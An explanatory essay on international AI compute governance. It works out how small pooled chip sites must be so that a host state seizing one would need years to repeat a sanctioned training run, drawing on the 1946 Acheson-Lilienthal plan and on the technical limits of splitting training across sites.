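# Keeping AI compute sites small while allowing large sanctioned training runs in an internationally pooled regime

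## What is a pooled compute regime, and why does site size matter?

In a pooled compute regime, states place most AI chips in declared, monitored facilities under shared rules. Some writers on international AI agreements have proposed such regimes, mainly so that nobody can train a dangerous model in secret. None exists as of December 2026.

The facilities must be in some country, and that country's government (the host state) could send in police or soldiers. Some designs therefore set a per-site cap, a limit on how much computing power one site may hold. A site is one campus of AI chips that a host could seize in a single act. The same designs often allow sanctioned runs, which are training runs that the regime approves and that an international project or a licensed developer carries out. Large runs normally use many chips on one campus.

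A smaller site is safer to lose. A larger site is easier to train on.

How much these two facts conflict depends partly on engineering. The evidence comes from hardware experiments, modelling, and untested proposals.

### Why chips are the thing to pool

Training a model takes algorithms, data, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". Algorithms and data are easy to copy, but chips are physical objects that must be made, shipped, housed and powered, and few firms can make them. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview from Epoch AI, a nonprofit institute that tracks the inputs to AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. Three firms make most of the fast memory that goes into them, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the most complex machine in the process. By late 2025 the five biggest designers had together delivered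 about 20 million of these chips, few enough that an inspectorate might be able to track them.

The nuclear industry is less concentrated than the AI supply chain. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that each good on the control list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

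Large numbers of chips can still go missing, however. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. If China joined a pooled regime, the regime would have inspectors inside the country, which export controls do not provide, but they would still have to find the chips that had already gone missing.

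Belfield also lists developments that would weaken the case for governing AI through chips: more computing power might stop producing better models, algorithms might become much more efficient, or developers might get better at distributed training, which spreads a training run over separate places. The last is awkward for a regime of small sites, whose own sanctioned runs need distributed training to work well.

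### How large a training run is

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second.

Chips differ in speed, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, computing power expressed as a number of Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak rate of operations on 8-bit numbers (a compact, low-precision format) by the H100's rate, then multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. This measures only arithmetic, so a cap written in H100-equivalents would treat two campuses with the same total alike even if their chips exchange data at very different speeds.

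The chips are used both to train models and to run them. A model consists largely of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, and training adjusts them. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. Inference is using the trained model to answer queries. The finished weights are a file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

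*Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l'intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026) estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly 10^27 operations, over forty times as many as the roughly 2.1 × 10^25 used for GPT-4, released in 2023. A forum post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives a similar figure of 1.3 × 10^27 operations for another 2026 model, which it identifies as probably Anthropic's Mythos 5.

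An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at its peak. Even if it sustained half of that, which is optimistic, one chip would need 10^12 seconds, or about 32,000 years, for a run of 10^27 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s working together would need just under four months. Dividing the run's total FLOP by the sustained speed of one seized site gives the catch-up time, which is how long that site, working alone, would need to repeat the sanctioned run.

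Many strong models don't need the largest training runs. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, relays a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, including reinforcement learning, and considers this bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. If a dangerous model takes a tenth of the compute, a site a tenth of the size can train it in the same time, so the per-site cap has to be lower. But a sanctioned run for a model of the same quality also needs fewer chips.

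Present-day campuses far exceed the hundred thousand chips in the example. Epoch AI puts the New Carlisle campus, which Amazon built for Anthropic, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and $35 billion in capital costs. By November 2026, Epoch AI was listing SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee as the world's largest AI data centre in *Our latest work*. It estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

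Much of the world's compute is used for things other than large training runs. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and split its compute that year roughly equally between inference and research and development. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas, who considers such experiments essential before a lab commits to a long and costly pretraining run. An international project would therefore need chips for experiments, for serving users and for the training run itself. A cap has to cover the experiment and inference chips too, since a host that seized them could try to train on them.

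### Monitored facilities and the people who would use them

A monitored facility is a data centre whose location and contents the state has declared, and where inspectors can check which chips are present and what they are running. The state need not own it. A company could keep its chips where they are and accept inspection. The owner of a small cluster might have to move it into a larger facility and use it remotely, as cloud customers already do. Large facilities are hard to hide anyway because they use so much power. A single chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, so a hundred thousand chips draw about 100 megawatts, not counting cooling.

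Checking what the chips are doing is harder than counting them. Belfield describes an idea from Shavit in which an auditor sends cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, not what it is computing.

Belfield sets out two options for who would carry out a sanctioned run, both of which recur in the literature. Companies could keep training models, with regulators approving each frontier run beforehand and an international agency checking on the regulators. Alternatively, the United States and its allies could run a joint public-private project and consolidate frontier training at facilities with extensive security. Tight security on a few campuses is a sensible way to protect the weights from thieves, but it offers much less protection against the host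 government.

### Why a host could take over a site

A state makes and enforces the law on its own territory, so it can generally enforce an expropriation there but not abroad. In a crisis, a chip's location therefore matters more than its owner's nationality. A treaty could declare the pooled sites off limits, but a host willing to seize one would also be willing to break the treaty.

The same problem arises in the American policy debate about commercial data centres abroad. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) studies the risks to the United States when its companies build in places such as the Gulf. Host governments may have legal powers to compel a company to disclose data or alter its operations. A host can also gain leverage without seizing anything, because a large data centre is slow and expensive to replace and its owner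 will concede a lot to keep it running. The study emphasises how much value a single facility holds in specialised chips, proprietary software, training data and model weights. It deals with private infrastructure, and no host has yet seized a frontier training campus under an international agreement. Its point about jurisdiction still applies, because a pooled site would also be subject to some government's authority.

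### The 1946 plan for dangerous nuclear plants

The idea of spreading facilities among nations to protect against seizure comes from the first months of the nuclear age. In January 1946 the US Secretary of State, James Byrnes, set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study the international control of atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and chaired by David Lilienthal, and their report is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

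Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, had no confidence in a treaty that relied on inspectors to enforce a ban on the bomb. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own and operate everything intrinsically dangerous, including uranium mines, separation plants and the reactors that produce plutonium. Nations and private firms could do the safer work under licence.

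This left the Authority's plants in countries that could seize them. The consultants did not think the Authority could defend a plant by force against its host, and expected any United Nations guard to be "little more than a token". They wanted the charter to include a plan for locating plants that would maintain a "strategic balance" among nations. If one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have similar plants within their own borders, so the seizure "need not place them at a disadvantage".

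*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* also proposed ways to slow down a country that seized the plants. Designers should minimize the danger the plants posed, and the Authority should keep only small stockpiles, where practicable in a form unsuitable for bombs. Even after a seizure, according to the report, a country would need "a year or more" to produce enough weapons to have an important influence on a war. The seizure would be an unmistakable warning, and other nations could use the time to prepare.

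The plan contained two separate protections: balance between countries, and delay if a government seizes a site. A per-site cap on AI chips is mainly meant to provide delay. Two enormous campuses in rival countries would keep those two countries in balance, but either government could seize its own campus and quickly train something dangerous, and every country without a campus would be left behind. Keeping each site small is meant to slow down a government that seizes one, regardless of what other countries have.

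In 1946, as with AI today, the starting position was lopsided. Hanford, Oak Ridge and Los Alamos were all in the United States, and *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* admitted that other nations could find security only in American good intentions or in secret programmes of their own. AI chips are less concentrated than that, but Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Dispersal would mean moving chips out of the United States or sending new ones elsewhere, and either would take time. The 1946 report reassured Americans that the existing plants would stay on their soil during the transition. This would leave the United States well placed if the plan broke down, so other countries had less reason to be reassured.

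The plan was never put into practice, so its dispersal principle has no operating record. Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman appointed to present the plan to the United Nations, amended its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected the amended version, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History.

### Where the nuclear analogy breaks down

A reactor can make plutonium without coordinating with other reactors. Nuclear plants do depend on each other for materials, since mines supply refineries and refineries supply reactors, but a plant with some stock in hand can keep running if a shipment arrives a week late. Planners can divide production among several countries and lose little beyond some economies of scale, because the output of the separate plants adds up.

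In a large training run, the chips depend on each other's results. Each group of chips takes the current weights, works through its share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then combine their results into one update, and the next step starts from the new weights. This cycle repeats a very large number of times, and if the results arrive slowly, expensive chips sit idle. The links that carry data between chips, racks and sites are called interconnect. On one campus these links are short and fast, but when the chips are in several countries, some of the data has to cross long-distance fibre.

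Plutonium from ten separate reactors can be pooled, but nobody can simply add together ten small models trained at separate sites to get one large model. A compute regime that follows the 1946 principle therefore puts a burden on the sanctioned run that the nuclear planners did not face, because the sites must stay connected to train a large model together. This dependence can also limit a host that seizes a site. Once the other sites cut the connection, the host has only that site's chips to train with, although it may still hold a full copy of the weights as they stood on that day.

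## How long would one seized site need to match the project's training run?

A host that seizes one site has the same kind of chips as the project behind the sanctioned run, only fewer of them. It can do the same training, but more slowly. Three quantities determine how slowly:

- s is the site's share of the pool's computing power.
- T is how long the sanctioned run takes.
- e is the splitting efficiency, the useful training that a split run achieves as a fraction of what the same chips would achieve on one campus.

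Suppose the sanctioned run uses the whole pool. If all the chips stood on one campus, the same training would take e × T, because no time would go to waste on links between sites. The seized site has a share s of the chips, so it works at s times the speed of that imaginary campus:

catch-up time = e × T / s

A site with a tenth of the pool therefore takes roughly ten times as long as the project. A per-site cap limits s and so guarantees a minimum delay, but a host with enough patience, electricity and working chips would eventually finish the run. The formula assumes the host starts from scratch, so a partly trained copy of the model in the site's storage would shorten the run.

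Splitting a run across sites makes the project's training less efficient. This helps a seizer, whose chips are all on one campus and so don't suffer the same loss. Suppose a site holds 8% of the pool and the sanctioned run lasts 105 days. If the project trains at an efficiency of 0.95, the site needs about 1,250 days to match the run. At 0.5, the project gets only about half as much training done in 105 days, and the site can match it in about 660. The project could make up the loss by running for 200 days, which would raise the site's time back to about 1,250 days but delay the project's model by about three months.

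### A pool of 10 gigawatts

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical cluster that is a good example, although it is meant for American companies short of electricity rather than for a treaty. Dedicated fibre would connect 23 sites in the eastern United States into one 10-gigawatt cluster, with each site near a gas power plant that has between 307 and 779 megawatts to spare. On a single campus, the training run would take 100 days and use about 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about fifty times as much as GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI calculates that exchanging updates between the sites would add at most five days. Using that upper limit, T is 105 days, e is 100/105, or about 0.95, and e × T is 100 days.

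An 800-megawatt site holds 8% of this pool, so it would need 100 / 0.08 = 1,250 days, or 3.4 years, to match the project's 100-day run. A 300-megawatt site holds 3% and would need about 3,300 days, or nine years. The run has 1.8 million training steps, each of which processes one batch of data. The whole pool would take about 4.8 seconds per step, while the 800-megawatt site would take a minute.

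These sites are small only in comparison with the pool. With the chips Epoch AI assumes, 800 megawatts would power about 740,000 H100-equivalents, slightly more than Amazon's New Carlisle campus has. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts Colossus 2 at 1.5 million H100-equivalents. It would hold about 16% of the pool and could repeat the run in a little over 600 days.

The list of power plants also shows why a regime would need a rule about the distance between sites. Two of the plants, Red Oak and Sayreville, are about a kilometre apart in New Jersey. One contingent of soldiers could seize both, so under a cap they count as a single site of 895 megawatts, with a catch-up time of about 1,120 days.

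### Working backwards to a cap

Negotiators would probably start with the delay they want and work out the share from it:

largest share = e × T / catch-up time

For a seized site to need at least two years to match a 100-day split run at an efficiency of 0.95, no site can hold more than 0.95 × 100 / 730, or about 13%, of the pool's compute. The pool then needs at least eight equal sites, since with seven each would hold about 14%. If the sites are unequal, the catch-up time depends on the largest one.

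If a site's cap is a share of the pool, the site can grow as the pool grows. If the pool doubles and every site keeps its 8%, each site doubles too. It still needs 1,250 days to match the project's newest run, but it can now repeat the previous one in 625. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, so the pool could double quickly. A cap on shares preserves the project's lead over any one host, but preventing a host from training a particular dangerous model requires a cap in H100-equivalents, which someone has to lower as training methods improve.

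### Several sites in one country

A government that hosts several sites can seize them all on the same day and combine their shares. To train one model on them, it has to link the sites, which causes splitting losses. If it splits its run as efficiently as the project did, the losses cancel and the catch-up time is T divided by the combined share. Three 300-megawatt sites in one country would take about 1,170 days to catch up, compared with 3,300 for one site alone.

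The concentration of chips in the United States makes this a serious problem. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) puts the American share of AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%. These figures are rough, since *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), one of the larger surveys, covers over 500 machines but captures only an estimated 10–20% of the total.

If a 10-gigawatt pool left its chips where such estimates place them, the United States could repeat a 105-day run in about 140 days and China in about 700, even if every site stayed within the cap. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, similarly estimate that an American national project could have four or five times the compute of the largest existing project just by bringing the country's chips under one organisation.

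For two years of catch-up time, a regime therefore needs both a per-site cap and a national cap of about 14%, which is less than a fifth of the current American share.

### Waiting for better methods

The formula treats the amount of training as fixed. In practice, developers keep finding ways to reach the same results with less compute, so a host might do better to wait for those methods than to start immediately.

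Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls threefold each year. The 800-megawatt site needs 3.42 years if it starts immediately. If it waits t years, the training itself takes only 3.42 / 3^t years:

- Waiting one year leaves 1.14 years of training, 2.14 in total.
- Waiting 1.2 years leaves 0.92 years of training, 2.12 in total.
- Waiting two years leaves 0.38 years of training, 2.38 in total.

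The host finishes soonest if it waits about 1.2 years before it starts training, taking about 2.1 years in total instead of 3.4. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) studied the same trade-off for a developer with a deadline and found that training should last 1/g years, where g is the continuous growth rate. For a threefold yearly gain, g is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.1, so training lasts 11 months whatever the size of the site. With a smaller site, the host waits longer before it starts. If C is the catch-up time without waiting, in years, the shortest total is (1 + ln(g × C)) / g. When C is less than 1/g, the host should start at once.

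Algorithmic progress is commonly estimated at about 3× a year, but that figure is uncertain. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated 3×, with a range of 2× to 6×. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about 3× from the falling price of running models, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists these figures with a guess of about 4× by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho found published estimates for pretraining ranging from 1.1× to 300×. His own best guess, which includes training after pretraining, is about 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50×.

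At the low extreme, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds progress of only about 1.6× a year when data and model size stay fixed. At the high extreme, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute any model has needed to reach a given level of capability. The 60× figure depends on the author's subjective weighting of those levels.

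The rate matters enormously for the smallest sites:

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | 800 MW site finishes after | 300 MW site finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 years | 9.1 years |
| 1.6× | 3.1 years | 5.2 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 3.0 years |
| 10× | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |
| 60× | 0.9 years | 1.1 years |

Shrinking the sites achieves little at high rates. At 60× a year, cutting a site from 800 to 300 megawatts delays the host by about three months.

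MIRI's measure is in one respect the closest to a seizer's position, because the seizer wants to reproduce a model that already exists and can train on its published outputs, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of the original model's capabilities with about 3% of the training compute. DistilBERT was much smaller and simpler than the models a regime would worry about.

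Waiting may also help a host less than the historical rate of algorithmic progress suggests. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformer, the design behind current language models. The transformer's efficiency advantage grows with scale, rising in the experiments from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16. Part of the historical rate may therefore come from developers doing larger runs with methods they already had. A host with a fixed number of chips can't get those gains by waiting, and needs new methods. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, far below any run that matters here, and they left out gains from better data.

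The host must also obtain the new methods. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a country that trails the leader by six months. In its calibration, 81% of that country's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader. This figure is a model output, not a measurement, but it suggests that a host could lose much of the benefit of waiting if everyone else stopped publishing.

A regime can try to slow algorithmic progress. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a joint American and Chinese slowdown called Plan A, governments hold back algorithmic research and progress comes mostly from additional compute. In the discussion of the scenario, others prefer to restrict the supply of chips and let algorithms improve. Holding back research removes a host's reward for waiting but lets sites grow, while restricting chips keeps sites small but lets a host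 gain more each year it waits.

If negotiators accept the threefold rate and still want two full years, the formula without waiting has to give about three years. The largest share one site can have in their 100-day run then falls from 13% to 8.6%, so the pool needs at least twelve equal sites instead of eight.

### A smaller run may be enough

A host may not need to match the sanctioned run, since many strong models take far less compute than the largest runs. The 800-megawatt site needs 125 days for a run a tenth of the size. A newer model can even take less compute than the one before it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training with a smaller model.

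In the example pool, the 800-megawatt site could repeat a run of 10^27 FLOP, about the size of GPT-6 Astra's, in roughly 25 days. A cap that looks strict beside the pool's sanctioned run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP therefore gives almost no protection against models of the kind that developers trained in 2026. Whoever sets the cap has to decide which model they want to stop a host from training, and the one from the sanctioned run is only one candidate.

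### Chips outside the sanctioned run

So far we have assumed that every chip in the pool works on the sanctioned run. If only half of them do, and the rest run experiments or serve users, the project does half as much training in the same time. The host can still use the whole site for its own run, so the 800-megawatt site's catch-up time falls from 1,250 days to 625.

Chips that the host already owns have a similar effect. If they amount to a share h of the pool, and the host can connect them to the site without much loss, the catch-up time becomes e × T / (s + h). *Introducing Plan A*, an essay on the AI Futures Project's proposal, reports that inspectors are expected to trace 98.5% of existing chips. If one host held all of the missing 1.5%, catching up would take about 1,050 days instead of 1,250 at an 800-megawatt site, and about 2,200 instead of 3,300 at a 300-megawatt site. Hidden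 chips weaken a strict cap more than a loose one, and beyond some point, looking for missing chips is more useful than dividing the sites further.

### How quickly others could respond

Whether 1,250 days is long enough depends on what everyone else can do in the meantime. Gan considers two rival countries that have paused development, one of which secretly resumes. The other keeps its lead only if it detects the breach and responds before the first catches up. Detection is immediate if soldiers occupy a campus, but it could take months if the host leaves the inspectors in place and disguises its own job as permitted work.

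Gan also shows how a response plan can go out of date. In his model, compute doubles every six months, and the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. A plan that relies on detection within ten months would therefore be fast enough at the start but too slow a year later. The numbers are illustrative and describe a national programme rather than a seized site, but any regime whose sites keep growing would face the same problem.

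Outsiders can stop a seized site in several ways, some much faster than others. Cutting the power is hard because a site usually draws on its host's own grid, so this works only where electricity or fuel comes from across a border.

Withholding spare parts is easier, since so few firms make the chips, but it works slowly. Suppose, for illustration, that a tenth of the remaining chips fail each year and the host can't replace them. The 800-megawatt site then takes 4.2 years instead of 3.4, if it starts at once. The 300-megawatt site takes about 24 years instead of nine. Attrition therefore extends long delays much more than short ones.

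Force is the fastest option. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Middle East. Brookings reports structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from the fire suppression systems. It also notes that disabling the cooling, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Air defences are expensive and may not stop a sustained attack by cheap drones, so a host would struggle to protect a seized campus for three years. But bombing it would be an act of war, and a nuclear-armed host might expect others not to try.

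Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from MIRI, a state that wants to leave would give twelve months' notice, and other members would supervise the removal of its chips during that time. If the state trained on an 800-megawatt site for those twelve months instead, it would complete about 29% of the example run. The draft also mentions placing important infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner withdrew.

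Other states could also respond by building more capacity. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends a notice period of only four months, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. He gives 12 months as the fastest planned time for a gigawatt-scale site, while Epoch AI puts the usual figure at about two years. In the example, the other states would hardly need to build, since the 9.2 gigawatts left in the pool could finish the sanctioned run in about 114 days. This response works well against a host that wants to get ahead of its rivals, but it doesn't help if the model is dangerous in anyone's hands, because a host that finishes three years late still has the model.

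### Longer runs on a smaller pool

The project can also change the length of its own run. A training run of a given size needs half as many chips if it takes twice as long. Halving the 10-gigawatt pool would therefore stretch the 100-day split run to 200 days, assuming efficiency stays at 0.95. For a two-year catch-up time, the largest share one site can hold then doubles to 26%, so four equal sites of 1.25 gigawatts are enough, where the larger pool needed eight of that size. Alternatively, the regime can keep eight sites at half the size, which doubles the catch-up time to about four years.

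The catch-up time is the size of the run divided by the speed of the site, so the smaller pool does not change it for a site of a given size. The smaller pool does let the project use fewer sites for the same protection, or make each one smaller. The project also has more time for each training step, so the same exchange of data between sites causes a smaller proportional delay.

Sevilla and colleagues argue that a training run should last no longer than 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of software and hardware progress, because a developer who started later with better hardware and methods would overtake a longer run. In 2022 they estimated this limit at 14 to 15 months. Epoch AI later calculated 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2, assuming yearly gains of threefold from software and 1.35-fold from hardware. Frontier runs have been getting about 1.4 times longer each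 year and would reach that limit around 2027.

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run* tests the theory against past runs and finds that two of its assumptions are false. The lengths of those runs are still consistent with all but the shortest of the proposed limits. The author still expects the practical maximum to be about a year as long as progress continues at its recent pace.

If the run lasted 8.6 months, the project could do the same training with about 3.8 gigawatts. Two years of catch-up time would then require three equal sites, or five if the host waits for methods to improve at the threefold rate. Even if three sites satisfy the formula, three hosts with a third of the pool each may be harder to accept politically than eight with an eighth each.

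Long runs also have practical drawbacks. Hardware breaks, and a bug discovered late can force engineers to discard months of work. Sevilla and colleagues mention that Meta, training its OPT model on 128 machines, could not keep the run going for more than a day or two without someone fixing a failure. A smaller pool of chips also leaves fewer for experiments and for serving users.

Competition and technical progress limit run length, and a regime could change both. A sole international project has no competitor that could start later with better methods, though it may still prefer to wait for them itself. If training methods improved by only 1.6× a year and the project bought no new hardware, the same calculation would allow runs of about two years. Slower progress would also let the project use fewer chips, and each seized site would take longer to catch up because a seizer would gain less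 by waiting for better methods.

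## Why are large training runs usually kept on one campus?

The splitting efficiency e depends on how much data the chips exchange during training and how long they can work between exchanges. Some exchanges happen hundreds of times per training step and are practical only between chips in the same rack, while others happen once per step and can cross much longer distances.

### What moves during one training step

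A language model is a stack of layers, often 60 or more. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers. Each layer multiplies these lists by its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token, and the training software measures the error.

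The software then goes through the layers in reverse order and calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These values are called gradients. An update rule called the optimiser uses them to adjust the weights, and the next step begins.

Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, give simple formulas for the sizes involved:

- activations = sequences × tokens per sequence × numbers per token × bytes per number
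- gradients = number of weights × bytes per number

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion weights in 61 layers and represents each token with 7,168 numbers. At two bytes per number, the activations passed from one layer to the next take up 59 megabytes for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. The gradients for the whole model take up 3.2 terabytes, regardless of batch size.

A current Nvidia GB300 chip has about 298 gigabytes of memory, so a model of this size has to be spread over many chips. The data these chips have to send each other depends on how engineers divide the model.

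### Four ways to divide the work

Tensor, expert and pipeline parallelism are forms of model sharding, in which each group of chips holds only part of the model. In data parallelism, each group holds a full copy. Large runs usually combine several of these methods.

**Tensor parallelism** splits each layer's weights across chips. Every chip calculates part of the layer's output, and the chips combine their parts before the calculation continues. In a standard design, this happens twice per layer on the way forward and twice on the way back, or 244 times for a model with 61 layers. The chips are mostly idle during these exchanges. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025), which describes the software Meta uses for its largest training clusters, notes that there is often no other calculation for the chips to do while they wait.

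If engineers put the two halves of every layer 1,000 kilometres apart, light would take about five milliseconds to travel between them through fibre. 244 exchanges would therefore add at least 1.2 seconds, even if the links had unlimited capacity. This delay would recur for each portion of the batch that the chips process in turn.

**Expert parallelism** is for models whose layers contain many smaller networks, called experts. A router sends each token to a few of them, such as six out of 384 in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the experts are on different chips, the token's activations have to travel to those chips and back in every such layer. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a token goes to at most six chips in this case, however many chips share the experts. Expert groups can therefore be much larger than tensor groups. But the next calculation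 needs the results, so the Nvidia team recommends keeping each expert group inside one rack.

**Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of chips a block of consecutive layers. A group sends activations only when it passes its work to the next group. Under the formulas in *On Harnessing Idle Compute at the Edge for Foundation Model Training* (2025), splitting each layer of a 61-layer model eight ways produces about 325 times as much traffic as splitting the model into four pipeline stages.

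Pipelines also tolerate delay better, because a group can work on one portion of the batch while another portion is in transit. Their weakness is idle time, because the later stages have nothing to do at the start of a step and the slowest stage limits the speed of the others. In one of Nvidia's tests, the first of four stages spent 29% of each step on transfers and waiting. With perfectly balanced stages, the idle time would have been 4.5%.

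**Data parallelism** gives each copy of the model different text to process, and the copies combine their gradients once per step. The transfer is large (3.2 terabytes in the DeepSeek example), but it can start before the backward pass has finished because the gradients of the last layers are ready first. Si and colleagues report that most of the transfer time often overlaps with the calculations. An extra five milliseconds adds little to a step that takes several seconds.

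A variant called fully sharded data parallelism saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip. The chips collect the missing weights just before they need them and repeat this for every portion of the batch. With one portion per step, this method sends about 1.5 times as much data as ordinary data parallelism. However, the weights don't depend on the calculation in progress, so the software can request them early. Fan and colleagues keep this traffic within a rack for the weights outside the experts, but send slices of the experts' weights, which make up most of a mixture-of-experts model, between racks.

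### The links between chips

Links get slower and delays get longer as the distance increases:

| Link | Capacity | Delay compared with the same rack | Suitable traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a rack | 900 gigabytes per second per chip | 1× | Tensor, expert |
| Between racks | 100 gigabytes per second per chip | 7× | Pipeline, expert weights |
| Between buildings | About 36 gigabytes per second per chip when all send at once | 30× | Pipeline, data |
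| Between regions | 16–48 petabits per second for each pair of regions | Depends on distance | Data |

The first two capacities are for Nvidia's GB300 racks, which hold 72 chips each. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives the same speed between racks, 800 gigabits per second, for the company's Fairwater data centres. Microsoft built these with two storeys to shorten the cables between racks.

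The delay figures come from Meta's cluster of more than 100,000 chips, which uses older hardware. Together, the chips could use 2.8 times the capacity of Meta's links between buildings. At that ratio, a chip with a 100-gigabyte-per-second link would get the 36 gigabytes per second shown in the table.

The regional figure comes from Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026), an account of the network for a one-gigawatt cluster. Such a connection could serve 20,000 to 60,000 chips at their full speed of 800 gigabits per second each, a small fraction of the chips on a large campus. Longer cables also need switches with more memory, because more data is already in transit when a congested switch signals the sender to pause.

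Tensor and expert parallelism should therefore stay within a rack. Pipeline parallelism can span a campus, and perhaps longer distances if the stages have enough computation to do during each transfer. Data parallelism is the natural choice between distant sites because it needs only one exchange per training step, and low-communication methods exchange data even less often.

### How small can a site be?

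If sites use data parallelism between them, each one must hold at least one working copy of the model, including the optimiser's own records. With AdamW, a common optimiser, a typical setup stores these for every weight:

- 2 bytes for the weight used in calculations
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise copy of the weight
- 8 bytes for two running averages that guide the updates

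At 16 bytes per weight, a model with two trillion weights needs 32 terabytes of memory. In principle, 108 GB300 chips, or one and a half racks, have enough. A model with five trillion weights needs 80 terabytes, or 269 chips in four racks.

In practice the chips also need memory for activations and for data in transit. Fan and colleagues ran a model with two trillion weights on 512 chips, 64 in each of eight racks. With short sequences, each chip used 272 gigabytes. The 16 bytes per weight, if spread evenly, would account for only about 63 of those. Engineers could probably fit the model on fewer chips by storing fewer activations and recalculating the rest when needed, but training would be slower.

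Microsoft gives a figure of about 140 kilowatts per rack, so the eight racks for a two-trillion-weight model need 1.1 megawatts, not counting cooling. If the requirements grow in proportion to the model, a five-trillion-weight model would need 20 racks and 2.8 megawatts. The 300-megawatt sites in the 10-gigawatt example pool are far above this minimum, and each could hold more than 250 copies of the two-trillion-weight model.

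So a site under any plausible per-site cap could still hold the entire model, and the cap would only limit how fast the site could train. The 512 chips in Nvidia's test performed about 6.4 × 10^17 operations per second, and at that speed a run of 10^27 FLOP would take 49 years.

Very small sites would also make poor use of long-distance fibre. The chips at a site can add up their gradients before sending them, so the amount of data leaving the site depends on the size of the model, not the number of chips. For a model with two trillion weights, each site has to send at least four terabytes per step. If a step takes five seconds, that is 6.4 terabits per second, whether the site has 512 chips or the roughly 150,000 that 300 megawatts would power. A regime that built hundreds of one-megawatt sites would need hundreds of these connections, each serving only a few racks.

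### The largest campuses in late 2026

Current campuses are around a thousand times larger than the technical minimum. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists three at the top in November 2026:

- Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, with 1,037 megawatts
- Colossus 2, with 946 megawatts
- OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, with 824 megawatts

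These figures cover the computing equipment but not the cooling. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the three is uncertain.

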